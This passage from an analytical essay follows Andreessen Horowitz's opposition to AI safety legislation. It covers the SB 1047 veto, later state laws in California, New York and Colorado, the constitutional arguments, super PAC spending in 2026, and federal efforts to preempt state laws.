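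This failed as a forecast. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Even if every curve flattens eventually, no one can tell from its shape how capable models will be when it does.

Casado acknowledged that a flattened curve can rise again after a technical advance. Such an advance came in September 2024 with reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. These models also strengthened his objection to the bill's threshold, which counted only the computation used in training.

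### The final votes and the veto

The Senate approved the final text by 30 votes to 9, according to the podcast The Dynamist. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed most closely with Casado on model size. He wrote that the bill could create "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which resembles Casado's preference for regulating applications. Both men wanted policy to rest on evidence, and Newsom complained that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

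Casado and Newsom drew different conclusions. Casado believed existing law covered AI until researchers had demonstrated a new risk. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to regulate more models, and a16z wanted the opposite.

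Newsom also left out most of the firm's disputed claims and did not mention open source, startups, perjury or the shutdown rule in his veto message. His own claim that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system was questionable, because the bill's main duties concerned the development and release of a model and did not require a separate safety review for each everyday use.

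### The firm's influence on the decision

The evidence that a16z influenced Newsom is circumstantial. Casado argued publicly against using model size as a measure of danger, and Newsom later gave a similar reason for his veto. But Y Combinator had also attacked the threshold, and Newsom named no company or investor in his message. Casado said on Krishnan's show that neither Andreessen nor Horowitz had told him to campaign and that he was acting from personal conviction. In the January 2026 episode, he said of SB 1047, "we got very involved".

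Many others were pressing Newsom or opposing the bill in public. The California Chamber of Commerce and other organizations sent him a *Request for Veto* (2024) that complained about "unrealistic guarantees" and kill switches. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical", a position close to the one Newsom rejected. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and a San Francisco Democrat, had come out against it in August. Given this opposition from companies and from within his own party, Newsom could have reached the same decision without a16z.

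Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, reported Casado's remarks at a Fortune event in December 2024, where he appeared with Dawn Song. Casado called SB 1047 the worst of the recent AI proposals because it made developers liable, which he considered a break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. He was less absolute than in August, allowing that developer liability was "maybe" worth trying for AI. He acknowledged that he had a bias as a venture capitalist. "So I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," he said, adding that he had been driving it on SB 1047. He hoped that academics and technologists would advise policymakers in future.

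## Episodes on state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

After the veto of SB 1047, people from a16z turned from a single bill to the question of which level of government may regulate AI. This change began in August 2025 with *The State of American AI Policy*, an episode of The a16z Show in which Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) described a shift in Washington from "pause AI" to winning a race with China. According to the episode notes, the earlier policies had caught technologists off guard, and supporters of those policies had wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear risk.

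Three weeks later, Matt Perault and Collin McCune explained what the firm wanted instead in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. "Little Tech" is the firm's name for startups and small builders. Perault complained that "99.9%" of the people they met thought the firm wanted no regulation.

### Regulating use instead of development

Perault said the core of the firm's policy is to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. A rule on use punishes someone who does harm with AI. His example was a Colorado proposal to state in law that using AI to violate the state's anti-discrimination statute is illegal. A rule on development tells a company how to build or test a model, for example by requiring a safety protocol before release. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, the first conversation in the AI Policy Brief series, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law drew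 a comparison with cars, saying California may set its own speed limits but should not redesign the engine for the whole country.

The duties in Colorado's existing AI law depend largely on how a business uses AI, but Perault opposed the law because it requires paperwork before anyone has suffered harm. The firm therefore objects to many preventive rules on use as well as to rules on development.

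Perault acknowledged the worry that his approach deals with harm only after it occurs, and replied, "that is how our legal system is designed". He compared preventive rules to a government that predicts who will commit crimes and acts against them first. The comparison is poor because product safety rules don't treat anyone as a suspect. Governments set standards for car brakes without waiting for crashes. Punishment after the fact also works better for fraud or discrimination, where courts can compensate the victims, than for the mass casualties that SB 1047 addressed. Perault did accept that existing law was "probably not where we end" and that evidence of a new marginal risk could justify going further.

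McCune said he could not think of "a single example across the portfolio" in which the firm argued for zero regulation. In June 2024, Midha had called for "zero liability at the model layer". His proposal did not contradict McCune's statement, since he also wanted to punish malicious users, but it came close to zero regulation for the companies that build models.

By 2025 the firm had changed its position on AI development, and Perault and McCune wanted Congress to take the lead in regulating it. They have been more specific about the rules they oppose than about those they would accept. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, from April 2026, they criticized mandatory safety reports. Perault also used the word "licensing" for any rule that required a model to reach a set score on a government test before release. He objected even to voluntary certification if it protected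 companies from lawsuits, because startups might struggle to afford it. He was more open to a federal body offering a range of affordable tests and letting consumers compare the results.

### The laws in California, New York and Colorado

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Perault called it "a set of disclosure requirements for model developers" in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its shutdown rule or its yearly audits.

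SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations but adds a revenue test, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test weakens McCune's objection that safety reports favor the companies "with the most lawyers", because a startup with less revenue does not have to publish a framework. If it trains a model above the computing threshold, it still has to publish the shorter release report and report incidents.

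Perault's general answer to assurances that a rule would cover only a handful of companies was that the firm wanted many companies, including future startups, to compete at the frontier. But a revenue test lets a newcomer reach the frontier before it faces all the duties. McCune's stronger objection was that such reports may not make anyone safer. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it.

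Perault and his guests discussed New York's RAISE Act before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Perault said the version the legislature had passed would require developers to adopt safety protocols, explain their testing in detail and safeguard against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53, California's disclosure law. Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Its start date is 1 January 2027.

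Colorado's AI Act, known as SB 205, deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems. A business has to determine whether its use of AI is high-risk and, if so, assess the system's likely effects. Perault argued that a startup without a lawyer would struggle even with the first step, and that an assessment might do little to remove bias. Colorado's governor and attorney general had pressed legislators to reconsider the law, and they had postponed it to the summer of 2026. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), published on the firm's website, notes that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court in April 2026.

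### The constitutional argument

The firm's legal argument starts from the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from it that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer at King & Spalding, explained the three branches of the dormant Commerce Clause on the AI Policy Brief. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state commerce, as New Jersey did when it closed its landfills to other states' garbage. It also may not regulate conduct in other states or burden interstate commerce far out of proportion to the local benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault concede that state AI laws rarely discriminate in this way, so their case depends on the other two branches.

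Perault pointed out that several California bills contained no words limiting them to California. In a16z's first Policy Brief conversation, Ramaswamy argued that no company can train separate versions of a model for fifty states, because training takes months and costs enormous sums. He concluded that a state that regulates training sets the rule for the whole country. Frazier considered this undemocratic, since Texans do not elect California's legislators.

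The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. A court asks whether the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits. Perault expected some state AI proposals to fail this test because he thought developers in other states would face significant costs and the benefits would be smaller than supporters believed.

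The best reply is a 2023 Supreme Court decision that the firm's guests discussed at length. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in conditions the state considered inhumane, wherever farmers raised them. Producers in other states had objected that they would have to change their farms. Mezzina concluded that a law's practical effects in other states do not by themselves make it invalid. By the same reasoning, California could require safety disclosures for models that companies offer to Californians.

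Disclosure is also a much lighter burden than the one Ramaswamy described, because a developer can send different reports to different states about the same model. Another guest, William Jay of the law firm Goodwin, accepted that the filing requirements might not be "a huge obstacle" if a court only weighed burdens against benefits. He was more troubled by the principle, because he read some of the laws as stopping a company from releasing a model anywhere until it had filed papers in one state.

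That concern limits how far the pork case supports the states. Mezzina distinguished a ban on selling certain pork in California from a ban on raising pigs a certain way in Iowa, which would still raise serious constitutional questions. SB 1047's duties before training look more like a rule about raising pigs. Open-source models add another problem, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control where people use them, whereas a farmer can set aside some pork for California and a website can block visitors from one state.

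In the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, Wiener said the bill covered anyone doing business in California. The firm found no such link in the text and argued that courts presume state laws apply only within the state. That presumption weakens the firm's later argument. Allon Kedem of Arnold & Porter told Perault that a court may read a law with no stated geographic limit as covering only products sold or used in the state, to avoid a constitutional problem. Omitting such a limit may therefore do a state law little harm. But Kedem's explanation does not fully support Wiener, because a law that regulates conduct elsewhere remains vulnerable if its only link to the state is that the company does business there.

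The *Pike* argument also lacks evidence, as the firm has yet to show that SB 53 or the RAISE Act would fail the test. Ramaswamy and Perault admit that judges almost never have the data to compare a law's costs with its benefits. They add that a law might survive even if it cost $2 for every $1 of benefit, because the burden has to be clearly excessive. They sensibly propose that legislatures publish estimates of costs and benefits with each AI bill and check them every six to twelve months, and they accept that better data could save some laws as well as defeat others.

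### Claims about open-source bans

In a16z's September 2025 episode, McCune mentioned bans on open source and said, "we're still kicking around that idea at the state level", but he did not name a bill. None of the three state laws discussed most often on the firm's shows bans open-source models. New York's original bill came closest, because it required safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a developer might not be able to maintain them once other people had the weights. That requirement could have prevented the release of a particularly dangerous model, but it would not have outlawed open source.

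Frazier put the number of AI bills before state legislatures in 2025 at about 1,100, so one of them may have contained such a ban. He also said the vast majority were narrow and dealt with local concerns, so the total is a poor measure of the burden on developers. In April 2026, Perault described an early Tennessee bill that would have made it a serious felony to use AI for work that requires a license, such as law or medicine. McCune replied, again imprecisely and without an example, that "probably 25 states" had something almost similar.

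### Political spending

McCune also said that industry's political money was "dwarfed" by ten years of spending by the effective altruist community, which has funded much work on AI risk. He gave no figures, and election records cannot be used to check the comparison because he was talking mainly about funding for think tanks and nonprofits, which those records do not cover.

Industry was ahead in election money when McCune spoke. In August, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, had raised $100 million from backers including a16z and OpenAI. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. McCune mentioned a16z's donation in the episode. The rival network, Public First, started months later, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).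 Andreessen and Horowitz eventually gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The safety side outspent its opponents in the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

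Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, so it is misleading to describe this as safety advocates against industry. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it went to elections.

Leading the Future gained little from the roughly $10 million it spent on the November general election. Most of the money went to safe seats, and the most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money the crypto and AI industries spent on competitive races had gone to losing candidates.

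### Federal preemption up to December 2026

Congress could remove many state laws at once through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, while a court victory would remove only one at a time. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, Kedem described three ways preemption happens. Congress can forbid certain state laws outright, a state law can conflict with a federal one, or federal rules can cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for the states. Preemption requires a federal law, but that law does not have to replace each state rule with a federal rule on the same subject. Congress cannot order states to pass laws or make their officials enforce federal ones.

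In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws. McCune was right that it would not have blocked every state law, since it exempted laws that apply generally, such as an ordinary fraud statute. But Perault later acknowledged that the firm's own position gave states more room, because it would let them pass fraud laws written specifically for AI. The firm had supported the moratorium even though it could have blocked some of the rules on harmful use that the firm said it wanted.

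The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. McCune blamed the defeat on poor organization and on "one or two Republican senators". Some senators may have switched sides once the moratorium was clearly failing, but such a lopsided vote is hard to attribute to one or two people.

In December 2025, President Trump tried another route with an executive order that told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* discussed the split the order exposed between Silicon Valley Republicans and populists in the party. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband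 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim is slightly too broad, because an agency's rules can override state law if Congress has given the agency that power.

The White House then sent Congress a legislative framework that would preempt state laws that placed undue burdens on AI but preserve the states' police powers and zoning laws. In a16z's April 2026 episode, McCune welcomed the framework and stressed that "we are not talking about preempting all state law". He thought Congress might act by the end of the year or might need two more years.

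The most detailed attempt came on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft covered laws on AI development, which is close to the distinction the firm had made. But it also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Perault had listed audits among the ideas he thought would burden startups without protecting people, although these would have applied to four of the largest developers. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption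 of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In early December 2026 the states still had their own AI laws and Congress had not agreed on a national standard. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. McCune said in April that Democrats wanted any federal law to include a safety framework like SB 53's. The firm could therefore get the single national rule it has asked for, but with reporting duties it has opposed.
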